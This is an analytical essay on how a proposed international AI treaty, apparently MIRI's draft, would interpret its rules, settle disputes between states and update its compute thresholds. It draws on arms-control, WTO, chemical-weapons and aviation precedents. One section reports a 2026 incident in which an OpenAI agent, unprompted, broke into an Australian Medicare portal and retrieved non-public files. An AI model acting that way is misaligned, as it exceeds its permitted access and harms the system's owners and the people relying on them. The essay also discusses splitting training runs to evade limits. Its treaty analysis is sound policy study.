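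The next day, Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser who had helped negotiate the treaty, wrote to McFarlane that the legal question was "ambiguous" (*Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*). Both governments agreed that "creating" a system could include developing and testing it, so Agreed Statement D seemed to permit both. But some lawyers thought the statement had to be read with the rest of the treaty, and that reading would restrict testing to fixed systems on land.

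Nitze also saw a practical danger in insisting on the literal wording of single sentences. The United States was accusing the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and that accusation depended on interpreting a different agreed statement in the light of the whole treaty. If the Americans insisted on literal readings, they would strengthen the Soviet defence.

Reagan's directive *NSDD 192* then called the broader interpretation "fully justified" but kept the programme within its existing plans. That restraint limited testing, and the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* show the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, complaining that one interception test had been "redesigned to miss". In 1987 Reagan asked the Pentagon, in *National Security Decision Directive 261*, to identify the first tests that would need the broader interpretation.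 Supporters wanted to go ahead with such tests, and the Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that the tests would make research faster and cheaper.

Congress prevented this. Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, studied the records in 1987 and rejected the new interpretation, and Congress then refused to fund tests that depended on it. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional interpretation in 1993. The treaty had a joint commission for ambiguous questions, but Weinberger saw no need to get into "haggling with the Soviets".

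A government bound by an AI treaty might similarly decide that a new research programme didn't "materially advance" anything. The American government would still depend on Congress for money, but China's leaders face no comparable legislature.

### An answer from the parties

The parties can decide together what a rule means. At the WTO, a three-quarters majority of members can adopt an interpretation that binds every member, though they must not use this power to bypass the rules on amendment. Members never formally used the power in the organisation's first 25 years.

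A less formal decision had more effect. One WTO agreement requires governments to leave a "reasonable interval" between publishing a new product rule and applying it. In 2001 trade ministers declared that this normally meant at least six months. The United States later banned clove cigarettes with three months' notice. In 2012 the appellate tribunal ruled against it on this point, treating the ministers' declaration as a later agreement under Article 31.

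The parties to an AI treaty could likewise declare that all training starting from the same weights counts as one run. Nobody could then accuse officials of inventing the rule, but the twenty runs would probably be over before enough governments had agreed. The MIRI draft also has no assembly where governments could vote on it.

In a joint commission, officials from the two sides meet, usually in private. The ABM Treaty's commission had some success in 1978, when it agreed on what it meant to test a weapon "in an ABM mode", which the treaty prohibited for air defences. In the 1990s the United States and Russia had to decide when a defence against shorter-range missiles became a forbidden defence against long-range ones. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation*, a report for Congress, covers the agreed statements that resulted in 1997. One of them allowed interceptors with speeds of up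 to 3 kilometres per second if the missiles used as test targets flew no faster than 5 kilometres per second and no farther than 3,500 kilometres.

Those talks took about four years, and the statements never took effect. Meanwhile, a Senate committee proposed a purely American definition in 1995, which would have bypassed the treaty's amendment procedure, according to *Analysis of 1995 Missile Defense Proposals in the Senate*. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

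The MIRI draft's council would work much like a joint commission. If the company with twenty runs were American, China could argue for counting the runs together and the United States could refuse, leaving the question open. If both countries had companies that used the same trick, they might quietly agree to count each run separately, and other parties could object but couldn't overturn that interpretation.

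### Guidance from technical staff

The European Union has already had to clarify rules about training compute. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models but defines those models only in broad terms. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply.

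According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video. A large model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, because training compute isn't decisive by itself. Models above 10^25 FLOP may face further duties because of the systemic risks they pose.

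The Commission's draft guidelines of April 2025 set the first threshold at 10^22 FLOP, and the Commission raised it tenfold after a month of public consultation. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the final text lists eight models that took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, to show roughly what size of model the threshold affects. The Commission plans to review the guidelines, and the law firm Orrick expects them to keep changing with the technology (*EU Commission*, 2025).

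The European rules also settle some questions that the MIRI draft leaves open. Under the Act's preamble, the compute total includes computation used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The guidelines accept estimates of that total accurate to within 30%. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

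Under that test, the company's 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP would make it a provider if the original model had taken 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, assuming the twenty runs counted as one modification. If the original had taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the company would be far below the threshold. A relative test makes sense for deciding who must write a model's documentation, but it would work badly in the MIRI draft because the largest existing models would get the largest allowance for further training.

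Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines aren't binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them, which gives companies a strong reason to follow them. A company that disagrees can go to the EU's courts, which have the final say on what the Act means. An international secretariat could publish similar guidance but would have less power to enforce it, and companies would have no court to appeal to unless the treaty created one.

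The MIRI draft gives its technical staff a narrower role. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each party, interprets the limits on research and answers questions from governments, organisations and individual researchers. The chemist with the new training method could ask it whether she may publish. But the draft gives the division no express power to say what counts as a single training run. The technical body could propose a new definition, which would change the rule rather than clarify it.

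Inspectors can check runs above 10^22 FLOP by comparing the code with the draft's list of approved techniques, so they don't have to judge how dangerous a technique is. But a harmless new method stays forbidden for these runs until staff approve it, and somebody has to decide whether a small variation on an approved technique is still the same technique. The list wouldn't catch the company with twenty runs, because a developer who counts each run separately never reaches the threshold.

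### Rulings in advance

Technical staff could also answer the company's question before the runs began. Suppose they ruled that runs starting from the same weights count together. The second run would bring the total to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so the company would need approval before starting it. The company would have to stop after the twelfth run, when the total reached 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP. It could plan its runs with these limits in mind, and other developers could follow the same rule if the staff published it without naming the applicant. The staff would also learn from such questions what developers wanted to try next.

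The danger is that staff would start making law. The Research Controls division can modify the limits on research as well as interpret them, so it could present a new restriction as a clarification. A change would apply only to future runs, but a clarification states what the rule has always meant, so a company that had finished its twenty runs a month earlier would have broken the treaty.

Officials may also interpret their powers broadly. American export rules treated many encryption products as munitions until 1996, which held back civilian use. Scher and colleagues compare the division to the agency that decides which nuclear information is secret under American law. That law treats categories of information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. A 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb might have tested whether this was constitutional,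 but the government dropped it. The division's interpretations could escape review in the same way. The commentary by Scher and colleagues would encourage broad interpretations, because it says the draft restricts research that "advances AI capabilities or performance" and leaves out the word "materially".

The council's veto offers some protection, but it would also let either leading power cancel a ruling that restricted its own companies. A treaty could instead let rulings stand unless a majority of all parties overturned them. It could also adopt the WTO's ban on using interpretation to bypass amendment, and protect anyone who had relied in good faith on an earlier ruling or a reasonable reading of the text. That protection should cover only the facts the applicant disclosed, because a company could otherwise ask about one small training run without disclosing that it was one of twenty.

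## Settling disputes between states

Guidance from technical staff helps a developer that asks before it acts, but it is less useful when two governments disagree about something one of them has already done. The complaining government wants a decision on that case, and the other may prefer to avoid one.

### From consultation to a court

Governments usually begin with consultation, or direct talks, which are inexpensive and private and don't expose either side to a defeat. Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt's *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2000) found that most trade complaints ended before a panel had ruled, and that accused governments were most likely to give way at that early stage. They had a reason to give way because a ruling could follow if the talks failed.

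If two states can't agree on what happened, they can ask outsiders to find out. In October 1904 Russian warships fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. A commission of five admirals from different countries heard witnesses and reported the following February that no torpedo boats had been there. The commission couldn't award damages, but Russia paid compensation.

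A mediator suggests terms, which either side can refuse. Arbitrators and judges issue decisions that bind both sides. Governments normally choose their arbitrators and agree on the question to put to them, whereas a court has permanent judges and its own procedure.

Mediation sometimes settles a dispute that a binding decision could not. In 1977 arbitrators awarded three disputed islands near Cape Horn to Chile. Argentina rejected the award, and the two countries nearly went to war the next year. Papal mediators helped them reach a treaty in 1984, which left the islands with Chile but limited its rights over the surrounding sea.

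A court's ruling binds a state because the state has consented to the court's jurisdiction. A government can consent to a single case after a dispute arises, accept a treaty clause covering future disputes, or declare that it accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Neither the United States nor China has such a declaration in force, so an AI treaty would need its own clause to give a court authority over them.

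A government might ignore a ruling even if it has agreed to compulsory arbitration. China joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which provides for such arbitration. The Philippines used it to challenge China's claims in the South China Sea and won in 2016, after three and a half years. China refused to take part and rejected the ruling.

### How many treaties provide for disputes

For *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions, Which Half Needs Explaining?* (2007), Barbara Koremenos took a random sample of international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. She found that about half had a provision for settling disputes.

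She found these provisions more often in agreements where cooperation was difficult because each party could gain by cheating while the others complied, a government might later regret a promise, or the parties were uncertain how things would turn out. Simpler agreements need them less. If two countries agree on a radio frequency for ships in distress, for example, neither gains much by using a different one.

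An AI treaty would have all of these problems. A secret training run could be very valuable, a new government might want to abandon its predecessor's promises, and nobody knows what the next algorithm will make possible. Given Koremenos's findings, the treaty's drafters would probably include a dispute procedure.

Her data cover what negotiators wrote, though, and a clause can go unused for decades. They also don't show that an AI treaty should have judges. The US–Soviet arms treaties also had to deal with cheating and uncertainty, and their drafters chose joint commissions instead.

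### Questions of fact and questions of law

In May 2021 air traffic controllers in Belarus told a Ryanair crew that there was a bomb on board and directed the plane to Minsk, where police arrested an opposition journalist. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, opened an investigation. By January 2022 its investigators had concluded that the threat was false, but they couldn't establish who was responsible for it. The controller who had handled the flight had since left Belarus, and he then supplied recordings. In July ICAO's council condemned the Belarusian government.

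This was a dispute of fact, so it needed investigators with access to witnesses and records. Interpreting aviation law more carefully wouldn't have settled it. In the WTO's clove cigarette case, by contrast, Indonesia and the United States needed a ruling on whether three months was a "reasonable interval".

Many AI disputes would involve both the facts and the meaning of a rule. For example, a late training stage could count as either pre-training or post-training under the MIRI draft. Inspectors can measure the computation and examine the training data, but somebody else has to decide where pre-training ends. Settling the meaning first helps because inspectors then know which facts matter and don't need to see the developer's other secrets.

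### Clarification under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one state can ask another about a possible violation without requesting a challenge inspection, and the other must reply within 10 days. The first state can also send its question through the OPCW's Executive Council. The council has 24 hours to pass it on, the accused state has 10 days to answer, and the council has another 24 hours to return the reply.

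If the reply is inadequate, the complaining party can ask for more, and the council can have the Director-General assemble experts to examine the evidence and write a factual report. If the concern remains 60 days after the request went to the council, the complaining party can seek a special session of all the members, provided a third of them support it. It can ask sooner if the matter is urgent. A party that took every step in turn would need at least 70 days to get that far.

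In October 2021, 45 parties asked Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia replied within the deadline, but largely with questions of its own, and the procedure could not make it give an informative answer.

A separate article covers disputes about what the convention means or how it applies. The parties must consult, and may take the dispute to the OPCW's own organs or, if both agree, to the ICJ. An accused state can therefore refuse to go to the court. The OPCW can also ask the court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it. Such an opinion isn't binding, although a government would find it awkward to defy. No case under the convention has reached the court by either route.

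### Panels and appeals at the WTO

At the WTO, a government that thinks another has broken a trade rule asks for consultations, and the other has 10 days to reply. If talks fail within 60 days, the complainant can demand a panel, normally of three experts, which decides both the facts and the law. Either side can then appeal, but only on points of law. Under the reverse consensus rule, the members adopt the result almost automatically.

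WTO rules allow about a year from the creation of a panel to the final ruling after an appeal, but cases take longer. Indonesia requested consultations about the US ban on clove cigarettes on 7 April 2010, and the WTO adopted the final ruling 748 days later, on 24 April 2012. The appeal took exactly the permitted 90 days, but the panel had taken more than 13 months. An American complaint about European subsidies to Airbus involved far more evidence. It began in October 2004 and did not reach a final ruling until June 2011.

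The appellate tribunal, called the Appellate Body, had seven seats and needed three members to hear a case. American officials complained that its members missed their deadlines, treated their own rulings as precedents and created obligations that governments had never accepted. The United States blocked one reappointment in 2016 and every appointment from 2017. When two of the last three members finished their terms in December 2019, the tribunal could no longer hear new cases. The remaining member left in November 2020, and nobody has replaced her.

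Panels still issue rulings, but a government that loses can appeal to the empty tribunal, which leaves the ruling without legal effect. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void". The United States itself did this in January 2023, after panels had ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

In 2020 the European Union, China and a group of other members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its participants promise in advance to send appeals to three arbitrators from a pool of ten. By mid-2025 it covered 57 WTO members, including Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States or India. It can work quickly. In a case about Chinese patent litigation, the arbitrators ruled in July 2025, 90 days after the EU appealed.

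Governments that want binding rulings can rebuild a tribunal without the member that disabled it. An AI treaty couldn't rely on this, because a tribunal without authority over the United States would miss much of the world's frontier AI development. Preventing vacancies would be safer. The ICJ's statute, unlike the WTO's rules, keeps judges in office until they are replaced, so a state can't empty the court by blocking elections.

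### A council as the judge

The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) normally deals with matters such as safety standards for aircraft. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, it also decides disputes about the convention when negotiation fails. The Council's 36 members are states, and a state can't vote in its own case. The loser can appeal to the International Court of Justice or to an arbitral tribunal.

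Qatar complained to the Council in October 2017 that four countries had closed their airspace to its aircraft. The four argued that the Council had no authority to hear the case because the dispute was really about foreign policy. The Council rejected that argument in June 2018, and the ICJ rejected their appeal in July 2020. They reopened their airspace in January 2021 as part of a political settlement, before the Council had decided whether the closure was legal.

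The Council first ruled on the merits of a dispute in May 2025. Australia and the Netherlands had brought a case against Russia over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The Council found that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft. The decision came 1,155 days after the application, although Dutch-led investigators had already done most of the fact-finding. Russia left the proceedings in 2024 and appealed to the ICJ in September 2025.

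A council of this kind already has technical staff and meets regularly, so setting it up as a court takes little. But its members are diplomats who vote as their governments instruct, so the right of appeal matters more than it would with independent judges.

### Article XI of the MIRI draft

Article XI of the MIRI draft also relies on a council. Any party can raise a concern about another's compliance, an ambiguous situation, or misuse of the draft's provisions on sabotage and military force. The party raising the concern notifies the other party and sends copies to the Director-General and the council. The other party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days.

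If that doesn't resolve the matter, the complaining party can ask the council to help adjudicate it. The council must share relevant information. It can also have the technical body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions, and recommend a solution. If the council finds a violation, it can impose penalties.

Scher and colleagues based the article on the Chemical Weapons Convention but cut the deadline for a reply from 10 days to five, because digital developments spread so fast. They think even five days may be too long. They hope the timetable is fast enough that parties will wait for a ruling before resorting to force, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from acting in what it considers self-defence.

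The text doesn't specify whether the five-day deadline runs from the notice or from the acknowledgement, which could make a difference of a day and a half. More seriously, the deadlines bind only the accused party, not the council.

Suppose a Japanese laboratory has approval from the American and Chinese inspectors for a pre-training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The last stage will use 5 × 10^23 FLOP and take about 15 days on 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. A former employee tells Brazilian officials that this stage will use material written for particular tasks. Brazil thinks that would make the stage post-training, which would put it at five times the legal limit.

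Brazil sends its notice at noon on a Monday, as the stage begins. Japan has to acknowledge it by midnight on Tuesday and, if the five days run from the notice, explain by noon on Saturday. On Saturday, when a third of the work is complete, Japan replies that the stage is ordinary pre-training.

On Sunday Brazil asks the council to step in. Suppose the council is unusually quick. It meets on the second Monday and asks the technical body for the training logs and a sample of the data. The staff tell the council on Thursday that the material is mostly task-specific, and the council holds a closed session on Friday. By then the facts are clear, and the remaining question is legal.

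Even if the United States and China agree on an answer by Saturday, the twelfth day, the laboratory will already have completed about four-fifths of the stage. If they disagree, Brazil has no further recourse, and the laboratory finishes the stage the following Tuesday. With 3,000 chips, it could have finished before Japan's explanation was due.

The draft lets the technical body pause a training run that shows worrying abilities, but it has no rule for pausing one in response to a complaint. The council's members would also be reviewing their own inspectors' decision.

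The table compares the draft with the older procedures.

| Procedure | Deadline for a first reply | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 36 hours to acknowledge; 5 days to explain | No deadline; 12 days in the hypothetical case |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 10 days | No binding ruling; special session possible after 60 days with the council |
| WTO | 10 days | 748 days in the clove cigarette case |
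| ICAO Council | Set by the Council in each case | 1,155 days in the MH17 case |

The draft seems fast largely because its timetable ends before the hard work of hearing evidence and writing a reasoned decision. The WTO's opening deadlines are also short, but that work took up most of the two years in the clove cigarette case.

### Whether an AI treaty needs a tribunal

The MIRI draft has no tribunal or arbitrators. It also leaves out the chemical weapons treaty's route to the ICJ, weak as that is.

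States have good reasons to settle disputes over AI through private talks rather than in court. Evidence about a secret data centre may come from spies, and a government is more likely to show it to another government in private than to a panel of foreign judges. Judges may know little about machine learning. And the United States and China could refuse to join a treaty that let a court rule on their military computing.

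Eric Posner and John Yoo argued more broadly in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005) that tribunals work best when they depend on the states that use them, because independent judges may impose decisions that those states won't accept. The Appellate Body's later fate fits their theory fairly well. American officials objected because they thought its members had stopped acting as the governments' agents.

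Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied in *Why States Create International Tribunals* (2005) that a tribunal's independence makes a state's promises credible, and that governments keep enough control through appointments, budgets and the wording of treaties. The WTO's experience with "appeals into the void" also supports their argument. Since 2019, a member outside the interim arrangement has been able to escape a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has too few members to hear the case, and this makes the member's promises less credible.

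The case for independent judges is stronger for AI than for trade because an unresolved dispute may lead to an attack. The draft allows a party to attack if it believes another is close to superintelligence. If the council is deadlocked, that party has no reason to wait for a ruling, and the timetable no longer serves its intended purpose.

Courts can rule quickly when the question is narrow. In December 2002 Russia asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to order the release of a fishing vessel that Australia had detained. The tribunal ruled on the terms of release in 21 days. In 2022 the International Court of Justice took 18 days to order Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine while the court considered the case, but Russia ignored the order.

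An AI treaty might therefore set up a standing list of lawyers and engineers, from which a panel of three would be chosen for each dispute. The technical body would establish the facts, and the panel would decide only what the rule meant, perhaps within ten days. It could pause a training run in the meantime. A rival could abuse this by complaining about every run, so the treaty would need to limit how many pauses each party could request. If Brazil could complain directly to the panel, it would get an answer with most of the stage still to run.

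The leading powers might accept such a panel only if its opinions were advisory. Advisory opinions would still be better than none, because other governments could see which side had the better argument before deciding whom to support.

Companies may also need a way to complain, since an inspector's mistake could seriously harm them. Under the MIRI draft, they would have to persuade their own governments to act for them. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would give appeal rights to every group in its proposed body, including companies, researchers, civil society and states, but it does not set out a tribunal to hear the appeals. Bayer also uses the WTO's binding dispute system as a model, although its appeals process had stopped working more than five years before her proposal.

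### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

A cross-border case in 2026 differed greatly from the disputes these procedures are designed to settle. In June, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching public spending on medicines for an internal test. Without being told to, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Most of the following timeline comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

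| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get data from another agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal and retrieves public and non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
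| 11 September | Staff see the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

The harm was small. The files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. The Australian government was angrier about the delay between discovery and notice. OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

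OpenAI was also following its own disclosure rules. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, which included six cases but not this one. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* explains that, for security reasons, OpenAI puts incidents affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track".

The factual question was what the agent had done, and for several days only OpenAI could answer it. Services Minister Katy Gallagher said the government hadn't been confident that it knew until the technical briefing, as reported in WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). There was also a legal question of whether anyone had committed a crime under Australian rules written for human hackers.

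An international forum could have helped with the first question. Its engineers could have examined OpenAI's logs, so that Australia didn't have to rely on the company's own account. They could also have checked whether the same models had entered government systems elsewhere.

A forum could also have provided a staffed contact point. OpenAI's email went unread for 35 and a half hours, so under a 36-hour deadline like Article XI's, Services Australia would have had 30 minutes left to acknowledge it. If a treaty had required notice within five days of discovery, Australia would have heard by about 17 August instead of 10 September.

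No forum could have helped during the first 54 days, because neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had noticed the breach. Article XI of the MIRI draft would probably not have applied, since the draft limits how developers build AI and doesn't prohibit an agent from breaking into a website. Australia might have used the article to ask whether the agent's training was legal, but that wasn't what it wanted to know.

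A procedure between states would also have suited this case poorly. Australia would have had to bring a complaint against the United States, an ally, over a private company's conduct. A state isn't normally responsible for what its companies do, although it mustn't knowingly let its territory be used to harm other countries. Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who could supply the logs.

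Governments have sometimes agreed to take on such claims. When fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in western Canada, damaged farms across the American border, the two governments in 1928 asked a joint commission to study the problem. They agreed to arbitration in 1935. The arbitrators awarded damages and set limits on the smelter's emissions, but did not issue their final decision until 1941.

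Australia's response was mostly domestic. In November its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case and promised a new regulator. The published recommendations call for officials to consider reporting deadlines but don't impose any (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). In its *Terms of Reference*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also wanted the review to inform Australia's work on common global standards for reporting safety incidents.

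Such a standard would put the duty to report on the company that holds the evidence, and governments wouldn't have to accuse each other. OpenAI has since shown that it can report much faster. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitored its models in real time during tests. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), he said this had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours.

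## Updating the rules as AI changes

A ruling can settle how a rule applies to one training run, but it can't fix a rule that no longer works. Limits on training compute would need updating more often than most treaty rules, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

### How a fixed threshold weakens

Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run at a threshold of T FLOP achieves what once took

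T × g^t.

The MIRI draft's ceiling is 10^24 FLOP. If g is 3, a run at the ceiling three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. If g is 6, the figure is 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by early 2026. At the faster rate, a legal run could match some of the largest runs of early 2026 within three years.

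The parties would have to divide the ceiling by the same factor to keep it as strict as it was originally. After three years it would be 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP if g is 3, or 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP if g is 6. The second figure is less than half the threshold below which the draft lets anyone train without permission.

The limit of 16 H100s on undeclared clusters also weakens. After three years of threefold annual gains, 16 H100s could do in 27 days what initially takes them two years. With sixfold annual gains, they could do it in less than four days. Preserving the original margin would mean cutting the limit to less than one H100. Scher and colleagues expect that governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. They think this may be impossible, and would be wrong even if it were possible.

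All this depends on g, which nobody knows well. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others that covered models from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) arrived at sixfold. It combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. On that scale, better methods and data raised frontier models by 0.297 points a year, while each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute added 0.168 points. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6.

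The second number is weakly supported. It comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. One family alone gives a 4-fold yearly reduction, and another gives a 20-fold reduction. Across all three, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold, including statistical error.

Other estimates are further apart. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* puts the gain at about 1.6 times a year when model size and data stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones, including improvements from post-training, and puts the gain at 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

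| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | What a run of 10^24 FLOP would match after three years |
|---|---|---|
| *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* | 1.6 times | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| MIRI, low end | 16 times | 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| MIRI, high end | 60 times | 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP |

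These researchers didn't all measure the same thing, and the last two rows are hard to take literally over three years. But a treaty's drafters would have to pick a number from this table.

They also couldn't assume that the same rate of algorithmic progress applies at every threshold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years (about 2.7 times a year) with a gain of perhaps 20-fold (about 1.35 times a year) for training at only 10^16 FLOP. If small runs do gain less, the draft's 10^22 limit would weaken more slowly than its ceiling. A cap might itself slow progress, because developers couldn't use methods that help only at larger scales.

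Or g could rise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models what happens when AI systems do a growing share of AI research. In 49% of its simulations, progress keeps accelerating even with no extra chips or human researchers. The rate of efficiency gains accounts for more of the uncertainty in that result than all the other inputs combined.

If the draft's ban on algorithmic research cut the yearly gain from threefold to 20%, the ceiling would weaken by a factor of only 1.7 in three years. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett co-wrote the draft, so he could be expected to support the ban, but the arithmetic supports his argument unless g is close to the bottom of the table.

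### Amendment, adjustment and tacit acceptance

Unless a treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification can take years. In July 2005 the parties to a convention on protecting nuclear material agreed to extend it to material in domestic use and storage. The amendment took effect in May 2016, after two-thirds of them had ratified it.

Drafters can avoid some of this by putting the details most likely to change into a technical annex with an easier procedure. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each state must ratify, but the parties can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment". They must first try for consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority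 of the others. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice. The parties have always reached consensus, perhaps because they knew a vote was possible.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol both adjusted and amended it at a meeting in London in June 1990. The adjustments turned a 50% cut in the main chlorofluorocarbons into a complete phase-out by 2000, and they took effect for all parties after eight months. The amendment added chemicals such as the solvent carbon tetrachloride. It took more than two years to take effect and then applied only to states that had ratified it.

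Shipping has a procedure called tacit acceptance, under which silence counts as agreement. Changes to the main convention on safety at sea once needed express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and several sets of amendments never received enough acceptances. Under the 1974 version, an amendment to most of the technical rules takes effect on a set date once two-thirds of the voting parties adopt it, unless objections come from more than a third of all parties or from parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A government that objects in time need not follow the amendment. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure for new security rules for ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002 and brought into effect in July 2004.

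Some treaties rely mainly on review conferences. Parties to the NPT meet every five years to examine how the treaty is working, but these conferences can't amend it, and its text has never changed. The 2015 and 2022 conferences couldn't agree on a final document.

### The 2019 change to the chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. It also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that parties must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. The schedules did not include any Novichoks at the time.

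The convention has a quicker procedure for technical changes than for amendments. The OPCW's Executive Council has 90 days to consider a proposal. If it recommends the change, the change is approved unless a party objects within another 90 days. It normally takes effect for all parties 180 days after approval, so an uncontested change can take 360 days.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to the convention's schedules on 16 October 2018. The council recommended the proposal on 14 January 2019, the last day allowed. Russia, which had its own list of additions, then objected, so the decision passed to the annual conference of all the members. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both the original proposal and a revised Russian one by consensus. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal. They were the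 first since the convention entered into force in 1997.

Russia's objection delayed the change by about eight months but couldn't have blocked it permanently, because the conference can decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. The delay also did limited harm, since poisoning people with a Novichok was already illegal. An AI treaty would depend more heavily on its lists and numerical limits. The MIRI draft has a general ban on seeking superintelligence, but inspectors would struggle to apply it to a training run that respected every limit.

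The table shows how much a compute threshold would weaken in the time each procedure took. Each period starts when governments adopted the change, except in the chemical weapons case, where it starts with the proposal.

| Procedure | Whom the change binds | Time in one case | Weakening if g is 3 | Weakening if g is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified amendment | States that ratify | 25 months (ozone, 1990–92) | 10 times | 44 times |
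| Chemical weapons schedules | All parties | 20 months (2018–20) | 6 times | 19 times |
| Tacit acceptance | All except those that object | 19 months (ship security, 2002–04) | 5.5 times | 16 times |
| Montreal adjustment | All parties | 8 months (1990–91) | 2 times | 3.4 times |

Scher and colleagues suggest that their draft could borrow language from the chemical weapons procedure. That procedure would give smaller states a say but would need much shorter deadlines.

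### Changing the MIRI draft

The draft lets the Director-General immediately change the training thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting for the council would pose a security risk. Such a change lasts 30 days and then continues only if the council approves it.

Article XIII is meant to help staff tell when the rules need changing. They can require tests of any model that comes out of a declared training run. Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP performs as well as one that took 10^24 FLOP two years earlier. The computation needed has fallen fivefold, so g is the square root of 5, or about 2.2, and staff can use that figure to propose lower limits. They can also check whether new prompting methods have made old models more capable.

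But these tests would miss a better method that someone had found and kept secret. Declared runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques, and smaller runs don't have to be declared at all. The estimate of g would therefore be least reliable when people were breaking the research ban, which is when staff would need it most.

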